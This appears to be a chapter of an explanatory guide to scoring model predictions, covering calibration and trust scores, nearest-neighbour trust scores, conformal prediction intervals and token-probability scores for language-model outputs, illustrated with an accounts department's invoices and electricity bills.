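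This is a fair defence of the class-level measures. It is weaker for NetTrustScore, because Wong and colleagues also recommend using it to choose the most trustworthy networks for possible deployment, and they hope such metrics will help regulators certify models. Selecting models by this score can favour exaggerated confidence, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of .90. If an engineer corrects the confidence to .70, the Brier score improves from .25 to .21, but question-answer trust falls from .66 to .58. A company that chose the version with the higher trust score would keep the overconfident one.

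Some researchers train models on a similar reward. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) computes a language model's confidence from its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The reward adds $\alpha$ times that confidence for a right answer and subtracts $\beta$ times it for a wrong one. Because the coefficients multiply the confidence instead of acting as exponents, raising $\beta$ raises the value that $p$, the chance of being right, must exceed before higher confidence increases the expected reward. That value is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or .75 if $\beta$ is three times $\alpha$. Above it, the reward still pushes confidence towards 1, whether $p$ is .76 or .99.

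An evaluator can compare models with the Brier or logarithmic rule and reserve question-answer trust for finding the classes with confident errors. Publishing accuracy and the two mean confidences next to any NetTrustScore, as Wong and colleagues did, lets readers see whether a higher score came from more right answers, more confidence in the right ones or less confidence in the wrong ones.

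## How can labelled examples score a new prediction?

The clerk doesn't yet have the correct answer for today's scan, but software can compare it with her department's file of past documents, whose correct answers are known. If the model calls the scan an invoice but the most similar past documents are receipts, the clerk has a reason to check it. Heinrich Jiang and colleagues at Google turned this idea into a formula in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. The formula works well on data with few measurements per input but much less well on photographs, which several later methods try to handle better.

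### The nearest-neighbour trust score

The score applies to classifiers and requires labelled examples and a way to measure the distance between two inputs. The computation has three steps.

1. Group the examples by their correct label. Within each class, find the distance from each example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and drop the fraction $\alpha$ of examples for which this distance is longest. These examples lie in the sparsest areas and may be outliers or labelling mistakes.
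2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of each class.
3. Take the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, and divide it by the distance to the predicted class.

With $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $H_c$ for the remaining examples of class $c$ and $d$ for distance, the score of a new input $x$ is

$$T(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat{y}} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat{y}})}$$

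A score above 1 means the predicted class is the nearest, and a score below 1 means another class is nearer. The score therefore compares the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest example.

Suppose the department's model sorts scans into three classes (invoices, receipts and credit notes), and two measurements describe each scan. The department has five labelled examples of each class, so with $\alpha = .2$ the filter drops one per class. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter here uses only the distance from each example to the nearest other example of the same class.

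| Class | Examples kept | Example dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Receipt | (7, 6), (7, 7), (8, 6), (8, 7) | (11, 6) |
| Credit note | (4, 10), (4, 11), (5, 10), (5, 11) | (1, 11) |

A new scan has coordinates (5, 6). It is 2 units from the nearest receipt, 4 from the nearest credit note and 5 from the nearest invoice. The score depends on which label the model predicted.

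| Model's label | Distance to that class | Distance to nearest other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Credit note | 4 | 2 | .50 |
| Invoice | 5 | 2 | .40 |

The filter matters here because it dropped the "invoice" at (5, 5), which is only 1 unit from the new scan and may be a misfiled receipt. If that example had stayed, the label "invoice" would have scored 2.00 and "receipt" 0.50. But the filter removes the same fraction of every class whether or not the class contains mistakes, so it can also discard rare documents with correct labels.

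Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't reflect how far away the examples are overall. A scan at (100, 100) is unlike anything in the file, but the label "credit note" scores almost exactly 1 because the scan is about 130 units from both the receipts and the credit notes. A scan halfway between two familiar groups would score about the same.

The score also depends on the units of measurement. If the software recorded the first measurement in millimetres instead of centimetres, every first coordinate would be ten times larger. The new scan would then be 20 units from the nearest receipt but still 4 from the nearest credit note, and the score for "receipt" would fall from 2.00 to .20. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for an implementation of the method, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. Seldon's software also returns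 the nearest class other than the predicted one, so a clerk could see that a doubtful "invoice" looks more like a receipt.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, very high and very low scores show whether the model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label for the measurements it receives. Nobody has this classifier in practice, but no model could do better with the same measurements.

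The theorem assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws from one source and that every class has some chance of appearing. Each class must lie mostly on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data have measurements. The rest of the class can be scattered noise, as long as $\alpha$ is larger than the share of noise. The theorem also requires technical conditions on how the density of examples changes near the edge of each class's dense region.

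The most important assumption connects distance to probability. For some margin $\gamma$, if an input's distance to the dense region of class A is less than $1-\gamma$ times its distance to that of class B, then A must be the more probable label. If the dense regions were known exactly, the result would follow almost at once:

$$T(x) < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model's label differs from the best label}$$

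$$T(x) > \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model's label is the best label}$$

In the first case, another class is so much nearer than the predicted one that it must be more probable. In the second, the predicted class is so much nearer than every other class that it must be the most probable. With $\gamma = .2$, the cut-offs are .80 and 1.25, and the theorem gives no guarantee for scores between them.

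The software has to estimate the dense regions from examples, and the error in this estimate widens the range of scores where the theorem guarantees nothing. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. The bound depends on the number of dimensions $d$ of the underlying surface, not on the number of measurements per example. Its slowest-shrinking term falls like $n^{-1/(2d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving that term takes 16 times as many examples if the surface has two dimensions, but about a trillion times as many if it has 20. The true error may fall faster than the bound, but the theorem offers little practical assurance for complicated data.

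Jiang and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, because the theorem concerns agreement with the best possible classifier, which can itself be wrong. Suppose that 55% of a certain kind of faded scan are receipts and 45% are credit notes. The best label for every such scan is "receipt", so a model that gives this label can earn a high trust score and still be wrong 45% of the time. In the paper's terms, the score can show when a classifier is making an "unreasonable" decision.

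### Tests on small tables and on images

The main experiments applied a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression to each of five small datasets from the public UCI repository. In each run, Jiang and colleagues split a dataset in half, computed the score from one half and evaluated it on the other, with $k$ fixed at 10 and $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation. They calculated the share of outputs above each percentile of the score that were correct, and the share of the lowest-scoring outputs that were wrong.

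Across the datasets and models tested, the trust score did better than the model's own confidence. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes, which ignores the model's label. On a small set of handwritten digits, the trust score's lead over confidence narrowed as the network trained longer and became more accurate.

The results on larger image collections were weaker. The networks were 99.07% accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.45% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 (objects in 10 classes) and 70.48% on CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 classes). Jiang and colleagues concluded that the score may offer little or no improvement over confidence for high-dimensional data, and they called the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". They also skipped the filter on all four collections to save time, so the theorem, which requires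 $\alpha$ to be above zero, doesn't cover these tests.

For images, they measured distance between representations, which are the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an image. The choice of representation determines which images count as neighbours. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel and still be close in a late layer. The paper is inconsistent about how much this choice matters. According to its introduction, the score's usefulness depends on the representation, and its review of related work reports that later layers generally do better, but its section on image results reports little difference between layers.

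Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, tested the score independently using its published code. They measured how well each method found errors using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method ranks most of the errors first, with few correct outputs among them. For a small network on MNIST, the trust score reached 52.2%, compared with 37.7% for confidence. It did worse on more complex images. Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces, and add that searching a large dataset for neighbours takes a lot of time and memory.

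Their own method instead uses labelled examples to train a second network, which estimates the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. If the first network is shown a receipt and gives .60 to "invoice" and .35 to "receipt", its confidence is .60, but the second network should learn to return .35 for inputs of this kind. When the correct label's probability is above one half, the prediction must be correct, because no other label can have a higher probability. The second network only estimates this probability, so an output above one half doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Even so, its estimates outperformed both confidence and the trust score in every setting they tried.

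Confidence also outperformed a simpler distance measure in a recent test. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image's features lay from the average features of correctly classified examples of the predicted class. This distance had an AUROC of .822, compared with .923 for confidence and .881 for a score combining distance, confidence and entropy. The 5,000 most trusted of the 10,000 test images included 8 errors when ranked by confidence, 34 by the combined score and 48 by distance alone.

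Gogulapati trained only one network and did not test the nearest-neighbour ratio, so the result is weak evidence against that ratio. But it shows that adding a second source of information can make a score worse. Gogulapati combined the sources with a logistic regression, which fits probabilities of error and does not directly optimise the ranking. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distances changed the order of the many images with confidence close to 1, but did not test this explanation.

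### Objections to the name and the scale

Three people reviewed the original paper for NIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference. One praised the theory and the simplicity of the algorithms, and another found the experiments persuasive but could not follow all the proofs. The third objected to the name, arguing that trust is a person's attitude and that the method takes no account of the person who will use the score. This reviewer maintained the objection, writing "I would caution against calling this trust" after reading the authors' reply.

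The same reviewer objected that the ratio can take any value from zero upwards, so a user can't tell what a score of 3 implies. Percentiles don't solve this, because an output at the 90th percentile does not have a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer also found it strange that the experiments seemed to take the percentiles from the test set. A clerk who receives documents one at a time can't rank today's scan against tomorrow's, so her department would have to set its cut-offs from earlier documents. If it has enough known answers, it can also check how accurate the outputs in each score range are, as it would for confidence.

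The reviewer also asked how well the modified nearest-neighbour classifier would perform by itself. This is worth checking before anyone adopts the score, because if the nearest examples give the right label more often than the model does, the department could use them to label documents instead. The score is most useful when the neighbours are less accurate than the model overall but tend to disagree with it on the outputs it gets wrong.

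Two later methods also use neighbours but take different information from them. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) scores a random forest's prediction by how often the forest misclassified nearby examples, with closer examples counting more. This score directly measures how well the model has done on similar inputs, and it always lies between 0 and 1. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the new input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the model's full list of probabilities.

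### Checking for expected features

Ghobrial and colleagues criticise the nearest-neighbour score for lacking transparency, because an operator can't tell what is wrong with an output from a ratio of distances between hidden features. Their alternative, described earlier, checks for a face, a palm or legs where a detector has marked a person. The extra detectors this requires are trained on labelled examples. Ghobrial and colleagues used existing detectors for faces and palms, but had to train one for legs, using the lower halves of people in labelled photographs.

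In tests on two collections, one of 902 images and one of 328,000, the score raised precision (the share of accepted detections that were real people) by about 20%, averaged over all the confidence thresholds tested. The gain was about 40% at low thresholds and vanished at high ones, where confidence had already removed most false detections. The score's cut-off was tuned at each confidence threshold for the best balance between precision and the share of real people found. An operator without labels for new images could not tune it this way, so the gain in use might be smaller.

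The choice of features had a large effect. Using faces alone gave a worse balance between precision and people found than using confidence alone. Adding palms helped slightly, but the score did better than confidence alone only when legs were added too, because many photographs show people from behind or with their hands hidden. An engineer therefore has to know which parts of an object are usually visible. The extra detectors, like the main one, can also fail on unfamiliar images.

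When a detector misses a person, there is no detection to score. Ghobrial and colleagues therefore add up the areas of all the low-confidence detections in an image and treat a large total as a sign that the detector has missed someone. This improved precision in finding images with missed people by about 5% on average.

### Distance to the average correct output

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, replace the stored examples with one average per class. For each class, they average the model's full lists of probabilities over all the training images it classified correctly. The score for a new image is the distance from its list of probabilities to the average for the predicted class. A shorter distance indicates a more trustworthy prediction, and the software returns "unknown" if the distance is above a threshold. A cautious choice of threshold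 is the shortest distance at which any training image was misclassified.

On MNIST, lowering the threshold from .80 to .05 raised the ratio of correct to incorrect predictions from 64:1 to 632:1, but meant rejecting about 8% of the images. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 197:1 to 536:1, with only 1.2% of the images rejected. These figures come from the images used for training, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

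Sikar and colleagues also gave the digit network images it had never learned to classify. At the .05 threshold, the method rejected 97% of pictures of animals and vehicles, but it accepted 39% of handwritten letters as digits. Some letters look a lot like digits, and the network's output for a lower-case z can be almost identical to its output for a 2. The method also rejected 32% of handwritten digits from another collection.

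The method takes little computation because it uses only the model's output, which also makes it similar to ordinary confidence. Suppose the average correct output for a class were full certainty. With ten classes, a distance below .05 would then require a confidence of at least .953, and any confidence above .965 would be enough. Between those values, the result would depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. The real averages are close to full certainty, so the .05 threshold works much like a confidence threshold of about .95. Sikar and colleagues report no comparison with such a threshold, so it is unclear how much using the averages improves on confidence alone.

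### TRUST

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, use no stored examples at all when they score an image. Their software makes small changes to the image until the network is almost certain of the label it has already chosen. It then compares the network's internal features for the original and altered images. If $\Delta x$ is the change to the image, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $L$ the network's loss (which is low when the network gives that label a high probability), the software looks for the change that minimises

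$$L(x + \Delta x, \hat{y}) + \lambda \lVert \Delta x \rVert_1$$

The second term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The TRUST score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Harikumar and Rana treat the altered image as an estimate of the nearest cluster of training data, so a high score should mean that the original was close to training images.

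The table shows accuracy on the images with the highest TRUST scores.

| Images | Top 20% | Top 60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 92.1% |
| TinyImageNet, selected classes | 100.0% | 93.3% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 92.2% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| CAMELYON-17 (breast cancer tissue) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose steadily on all four collections as Harikumar and Rana kept fewer images. With dropout, a common method that runs the network many times with random parts switched off, accuracy on the tissue images rose and fell. But the 6.5% error rate among the most trusted fifth of the tissue images is too high for a hospital to accept those predictions unchecked.

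The comparison with simpler scores is less convincing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in the top 20% of images was about 92% for several baselines, barely different from accuracy on all images. Gogulapati's network had a similar overall accuracy, and its plain confidence gave 98.8% accuracy in the top 80%, compared with 98.2% for TRUST. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that confidence is better, but it suggests that the baselines in the TRUST paper were unusually weak. An image that the network misclassifies with near certainty also needs very little change, so it will probably get a high score.

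TRUST can take several seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, and Harikumar and Rana say this rules out real-time use. They tested it only on images and found it less effective with small networks.

### Using the score to lengthen lists of possible labels

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) uses the nearest-neighbour ratio in software that gives the user a list of possible labels, instead of accepting or rejecting one label. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the length of such lists, and can make 90% of them contain the correct label. But the 90% is an average, and the lists miss the correct label much more often when the model is confident and wrong.

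Ideally, the software would lengthen the list whenever the correct label ranks low among the model's probabilities. This rank is unknown for a new image, so Kaur and colleagues use the trust score and confidence instead. The trust score is only a rough substitute. On four large image collections, its rank correlation with the position of the correct label ranged from −.29 to −.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

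The researchers tested the method by grouping images by confidence and by the true rank of the correct label, then measuring how far coverage in each group was from 90%. On ImageNet, the average gap fell from 33.1 to 23.7 percentage points, but the average list grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. A user may find a list of 22 labels useless even if it contains the right one. How much the lists grow depends on the rule for choosing labels. With a rule designed to keep lists short, the gap fell by about as much, and the average list grew only from 3.0 labels to 5.8.

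Another test applied the method to photographs of 114 skin conditions, without giving the software the patients' skin types. The average coverage gap across skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 percentage points, and coverage for the worst-served group rose from 86% to 87%. These changes are about the size of the standard errors, so they are weak evidence of fairer coverage.

### Choosing between the methods

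| Method | What it needs besides the model | What tests showed it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | Stored labelled examples and a suitable distance | Errors on small tables and handwritten digits, with little or no gain over confidence on harder images |
| Expected features | A detector for each feature | False detections of people, mainly at low confidence thresholds |
| Average correct output | One average output per class | Pictures that aren't digits, but only some handwritten letters |
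| TRUST | Access to the network's internals and seconds of computing per image | Errors in four image collections |
| Lists adjusted by trust score | Stored examples and a separate labelled set for choosing list lengths | Images for which ordinary lists too often miss the correct label |

No study has compared all five on the same outputs. The nearest-neighbour ratio is the natural first choice for the accounts department, because the department has labelled documents and can describe each one with a few measurements. To test the ratio, the department can compute it and the model's confidence for a few hundred past documents kept out of the stored examples, then compare their AUROCs. If the ratio doesn't rank errors better than confidence does, the department has little reason to maintain a second score.

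## How are predictions of a number scored?

Labels can be scored as right or wrong, but a predicted number is almost never exactly right, so its score has to reflect how far off it was. Suppose the accounts department uses a second model to forecast each site's monthly electricity bill. The model predicts £120 for one site, and the actual bill is £150. The difference between the observed and expected values, here £30, is called the residual.

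Whether 30 is a lot depends on how far the forecasts usually miss. The standardised residual divides the residual by the standard deviation of the errors. With $y$ for the observed value, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation,

$$z = \frac{y - \hat{y}}{\sigma} = \frac{150 - 120}{10} = 3$$

At a site where the standard deviation is £40, the same £30 residual would give a $z$ of only 0.75. Both the residual and the standardised residual are retrospective scores.

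If the standard deviation is wrong, the score is misleading. In *Degrees of uncertainty*, Strickland, Ghisoni and colleagues (2025) built a model to estimate the core body temperature of firefighters, miners and other workers from heart rate, skin temperature and similar data. For comparison, they rebuilt ECTemp, an established algorithm that computes a standard deviation for each estimate. ECTemp's typical error was .34 °C, not much worse than the new model's .29 °C. But the ranges calculated from its standard deviations, which should have covered 90% of measured temperatures, covered only 14.78%. The standard deviations were too small, so using them to compute $z$ would make ordinary errors look extreme.

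### From a residual to a tail probability

A tail probability is the chance of an error at least as large as the one observed, if the model is performing as usual. Turning a $z$ of 3 into a tail probability requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The table shows the probability of an error of 30 or more in either direction under each assumed distribution, all with a standard deviation of 10.

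| Assumption about the errors | Tail probability |
|---|---|
| Normal, averaging zero | .27% |
| Normal, but forecasts run 10 too low on average | 2.3% |
| Laplace (more very small and very large errors than the normal), averaging zero | 1.4% |
| Any distribution averaging zero | at most 11% |

The figure of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370, therefore depends on the errors being normal and centred on zero. The last row gives the upper limit from Chebyshev's inequality, $1/z^2$, which holds for any distribution. Strickland and colleagues found that their model's errors were not normal and grew larger at predicted temperatures above about 38 °C. Using a single standard deviation for all temperatures would make errors look rarer than they are in the range where heat illness is a danger.

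A tail probability is also not the chance that something is wrong with the bill. Among 10,000 ordinary bills with normally distributed errors, about 27 will have a $z$ above 3 or below −3. If mistakes push another 27 bills past those limits, about half of the bills the clerk pulls out will be fine, even though each has a tail probability of 0.27% or less.

### Model, measurement or situation?

A large residual shows that two numbers disagree, but not why. The forecasting model may have missed a price rise, in which case an engineer should fix the model. The software that reads the bill may have mistaken £120 for £150, or the meter reading may be wrong, and in either case the clerk should correct the record. Or the site may really have used more electricity because someone left the heating on, which the site manager would want to know.

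In brain research, a model predicts a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers treat the gap between predicted and actual age as a possible sign of delayed or accelerated development. People can easily settle on that explanation, but the scan or the model could also cause the gap, even though the actual age is hardly in doubt. Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, point out that the gap depends on age itself and is affected by regression to the mean. A model that pulls its predictions towards the average age will make young children look advanced and older teenagers look delayed, whatever their development.

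A reviewer can usually narrow down the cause by starting with the explanation that is easiest to check. The clerk can reopen the scan of the bill and ask for a second meter reading. If the reference instrument has a known error, a residual of that size isn't evidence against the model. For example, the swallowed sensors that supplied most of Strickland and colleagues' reference temperatures are off by 0.1 to 0.2 °C. The reviewer can then check the model's inputs, since a good model can produce a bad forecast if it is given the wrong floor area.

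If the bill and the inputs are right, comparing the residual with others can help explain it. When every site with the same supplier is about £30 over its forecast this month, a price rise is likely. When one site is over its forecast every month, the model is probably missing something about that site. When the residual is large for one site in one month only, the best explanation is an unusual event there. A gap in the model can't always be separated from an unusual event, since a site manager would treat heating left on over a weekend as an event and an engineer would treat it as a missing input.

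### Split conformal prediction

The residual can't be calculated until the bill arrives, but past residuals can show how far off the forecast might be. A prediction interval is a range around the forecast, and its coverage is the share of cases in which the observed value falls inside. Conformal prediction, which the previous section described for lists of labels, can set this range without assuming that errors are normally distributed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the split version, which has four steps.

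1. Divide the past cases into two parts and fit the model on one part only.
2. Use the model to predict the $n$ cases in the other part, called the calibration set, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

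Suppose the calibration set has 19 past bills, with these absolute errors in pounds:

1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 24

For 90% coverage, $k = .9 \times 20 = 18$. The 18th smallest error is 16, so the interval for the new bill is 120 ± 16, or £104 to £136. The £150 bill falls outside this interval.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the new error is ranked together with the 19 old ones. If all 20 errors come from the same process, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, which is exactly when it fits within the margin. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) Rounding 90% of 19 to 17 and using the 17th smallest error as the margin would guarantee only 85% coverage.

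Higher coverage needs more data. For 95% coverage, the margin would be the largest of the 19 errors, £24. For 99%, it would be the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19, so only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee that coverage. The department would need at least 99 past errors to get a finite interval.

The same counting gives a tail probability that doesn't depend on the normal curve. The new error of 30 is larger than all 19 past errors, which would happen by chance 1 time in 20, or 5%. These 19 errors have a standard deviation of about 10 around zero, so the normal calculation gives .27%. This is lower than 5% because the calculation assumes the shape of the curve. It would take about 370 past errors for ranks alone to give a probability that low.

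A poor model can still produce intervals with correct coverage, but they have to be wide enough to include its errors. In *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) estimated blood pressure from wearable sensors as 483 people went about their day. The systolic estimates were off by about 14 mmHg on average, while the industry standard for a top-grade device is less than 5. Intervals meant to cover 90% of the reference readings covered 89.09% by day and 91.72% at night.

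### What the guarantee assumes

The counting argument works only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning the old and new cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from one stable source are exchangeable, but bills from before and after a price rise are not, because the new bills tend to have larger errors.

Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, that coverage may fall below its target when exchangeability fails. They add that wider intervals signal the problem. This signal can only help when the width varies from case to case. In the basic method, the margin stays at £16 however strange the new bill is, so the department would have to notice the problem by counting the bills that fall outside their intervals.

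Many uses of the method do not strictly meet its assumption that the data are exchangeable. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* describes hourly forecasts with margins set from the last 14 days of the training data. Hospital hours are not exchangeable, since a busy hour tends to follow another busy hour. The results were still close to target.

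| Target coverage | Observed coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.4% | 15.5 patients |
| 95% | 94.0% | 17.8 patients |

Here the evidence for the intervals is how often they contained the actual number of patients in later data, not the theorem. A manager planning staff for the next hour would also have to decide whether an interval of about eight patients either side of the forecast is narrow enough to use.

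Even with exchangeable cases, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the department might have drawn. *Extreme conformal prediction* gives the distribution of the true coverage for one fixed set. With 19 independent past errors and no ties, it is a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its mean is 90%, but there is about an 8% chance that the margin will cover fewer than 80% of future bills. With 199 past errors, the true coverage will usually be within about four percentage points of 90%.

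### Average coverage and individual cases

Coverage can also be right on average but wrong for a particular kind of case. Kaur and colleagues describe a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and hard in the rest. A method that always covers the easy cases and never covers the hard ones still reaches 90% coverage. Their lists of labels used nearest-neighbour trust scores to reduce this problem.

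Boruah (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, which predicted how much repeated stress 437 steels could withstand from their composition and processing. The predictions were off by 18.3 megapascals on average, for strengths between 225 and 1,190 megapascals. Over 50 random splits of the data, the basic method with a 90% target covered 91.8% of steels overall but only 75.8% of those in the quarter with the highest predicted strength. Errors were larger for strong steels, so a margin that suited the whole collection was too small for them and larger than necessary for the others. An engineer designing a part from strong steel would therefore be relying on the intervals that fail most often.

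*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. When inputs are continuous measurements, a new case hardly ever exactly matches a past one, so past errors are informative about the new case only if similar cases have similar errors, which is an assumption about the data.

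### Margins that vary with difficulty

One remedy is to scale each error by how hard the case looked beforehand. With $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ for the estimated difficulty of a case with inputs $x$, the calibration step sorts the ratios

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\hat{\sigma}(x_i)}$$

and takes the one in position $k$, as before. If that ratio is $\hat{q}$, the interval for a new case is $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}(x)$.

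Suppose the estimated difficulty is 5 for an office and 20 for a warehouse with old heaters, and the 18th smallest of the 19 ratios is 1.6. Multiplying each difficulty by 1.6 gives margins of £8 and £32. If both forecasts are £120, the interval is £112 to £128 for the office and £88 to £152 for the warehouse. A £150 bill would fall outside the interval only for the office.

Jeliazkova and colleagues list several ways to estimate difficulty: measuring the disagreement among models, measuring the distance to the nearest known examples, and training a second model to predict the size of the error. They caution that errors don't necessarily grow with distance. Boruah trained a second model on errors for steels that the first model had not seen, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. The average guarantee holds even when the difficulty estimate is bad, as long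 as the estimate was fitted without the calibration cases, but the intervals will be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others.

Another remedy is to group the cases and compute a separate margin for each group. Boruah tried this with four groups based on predicted strength. A follow-up, *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026), repeated the tests on new random splits of the same steels, with these results for a 90% target.

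| Method | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | All steels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for all | 98.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 73.5% | 91.2% |
| Margin scaled by difficulty | 92.7% | 94.6% | 90.7% | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Separate margin for each quarter | 92.6% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

In the first study, scaling by difficulty added nothing to the average width, while separate margins made the intervals 12% wider. Part of that extra width arises because the formula rounds up, which has a larger effect in small groups. With all 87 calibration cases, it takes the 80th smallest error, at the 92nd percentile. With the roughly 22 cases in each quarter, it takes the 21st, at the 95th percentile. When Boruah dropped the rounding in the follow-up, the extra width disappeared, but so did the guarantee, and coverage fell to 86.5%.

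The follow-up also covered concrete, superconductors, electronic materials and California house prices, and the scaled margins did less well there than the steel results suggested. Boruah corrected for the worst of four groups looking bad by chance. On the steel data, with about 22 test cases per group, even a perfect method would show a shortfall of 6 to 10 percentage points in its worst group. After this correction, the single margin still had uneven coverage on four of the five datasets, and the scaled margins on three. Separate margins passed on all five, but Boruah's criterion was lenient, and their coverage looked less even on three datasets when Boruah checked eighths instead of quarters. The guarantee applies to the groups an engineer chose in advance, and a smaller group inside one of them can still have poor coverage.

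### Width as a trust score

An interval's width can serve as a predictive score, since a narrower interval suggests a more reliable prediction. But the basic method gives every output the same width, so it can't help the clerk decide which forecasts to check. With scaled margins, $\hat{q}$ is the same for every case, so the ranking comes entirely from the difficulty estimate. The conformal step sets the scale of the intervals, much as recalibration corrects a classifier's confidences without changing their order.

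Jeliazkova and colleagues applied scaled margins to chemical models and found that the interval widths correlated strongly with an older reliability index based partly on a chemical's similarity to the training data. This supports the idea that width reflects how unfamiliar a chemical is, but it is not direct evidence that narrow intervals have small errors. A department can test that by ranking past outputs by width and comparing that ranking with their absolute errors.

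Intervals can also be too wide to be useful. Akdoğan (2026), in *Trust Beyond Accuracy*, predicted the temperature at which 410 polymers soften. Overall coverage was close to its target, but the intervals were often too wide to rank candidate materials, and coverage was less reliable for some groups, including polymers unlike those in the training data. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a model rated answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The method with coverage closest to the 90% target produced intervals with an average width of 3.05, on a scale with a width of 4. Some other methods returned the full range from 1 to 5 for every answer, which guarantees coverage but gives a reviewer no information.

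## How are text and extracted data from language models scored?

An electricity bill is a single number, so it's easy to measure how far a forecast missed it. A language model's answer is text, and many different wordings can be correct. If the clerk asks which city a supplier is based in, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital, Paris" are all right, but a program that compares letters will match only the first with a reference answer of "Paris". A looser comparison needs judgement, because whether "1998" is correct when the reference is "1 October 1998" depends on why someone asked.

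The clerk also usually needs the score before a reference answer exists. For text, substitutes for that answer include the model's own probabilities, its other answers to the same question, a second model's assessment and public databases.

Companies often ask for structured output, in which the model fills in named fields such as a date and an amount. These values are easier to compare with a reference when there is one. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example. A text states that a payment of $1,530.00 went to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The model returns the right vendor and currency, but gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February.

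### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some providers let software read these probabilities. Suppose the model wrote the wrong total as three tokens, "1530", "." and "50", with probabilities of .98, .99 and .55. Their product, .53, is the probability of the whole string. Products shrink as answers get longer (twenty tokens at .95 each give only .36), so engineers usually average the logarithms. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

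$$\text{score} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

This gives .81 for the total. The average obscures much of the model's uncertainty about the last token, so some scores use the lowest token probability instead, which is .55 here.

The probabilities are not checked against any source outside the model. They measure how likely the model was to produce the text, not how likely the text is to be true. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of .5, "It's Paris" .3 and "France's capital, Paris" .2. All its probability is on the same city, but no single wording scores above .5. A wrong answer can also score high. If scanning software turns a smudged 3 into an 8, a model that faithfully copies the 8 will probably do so with high probability.

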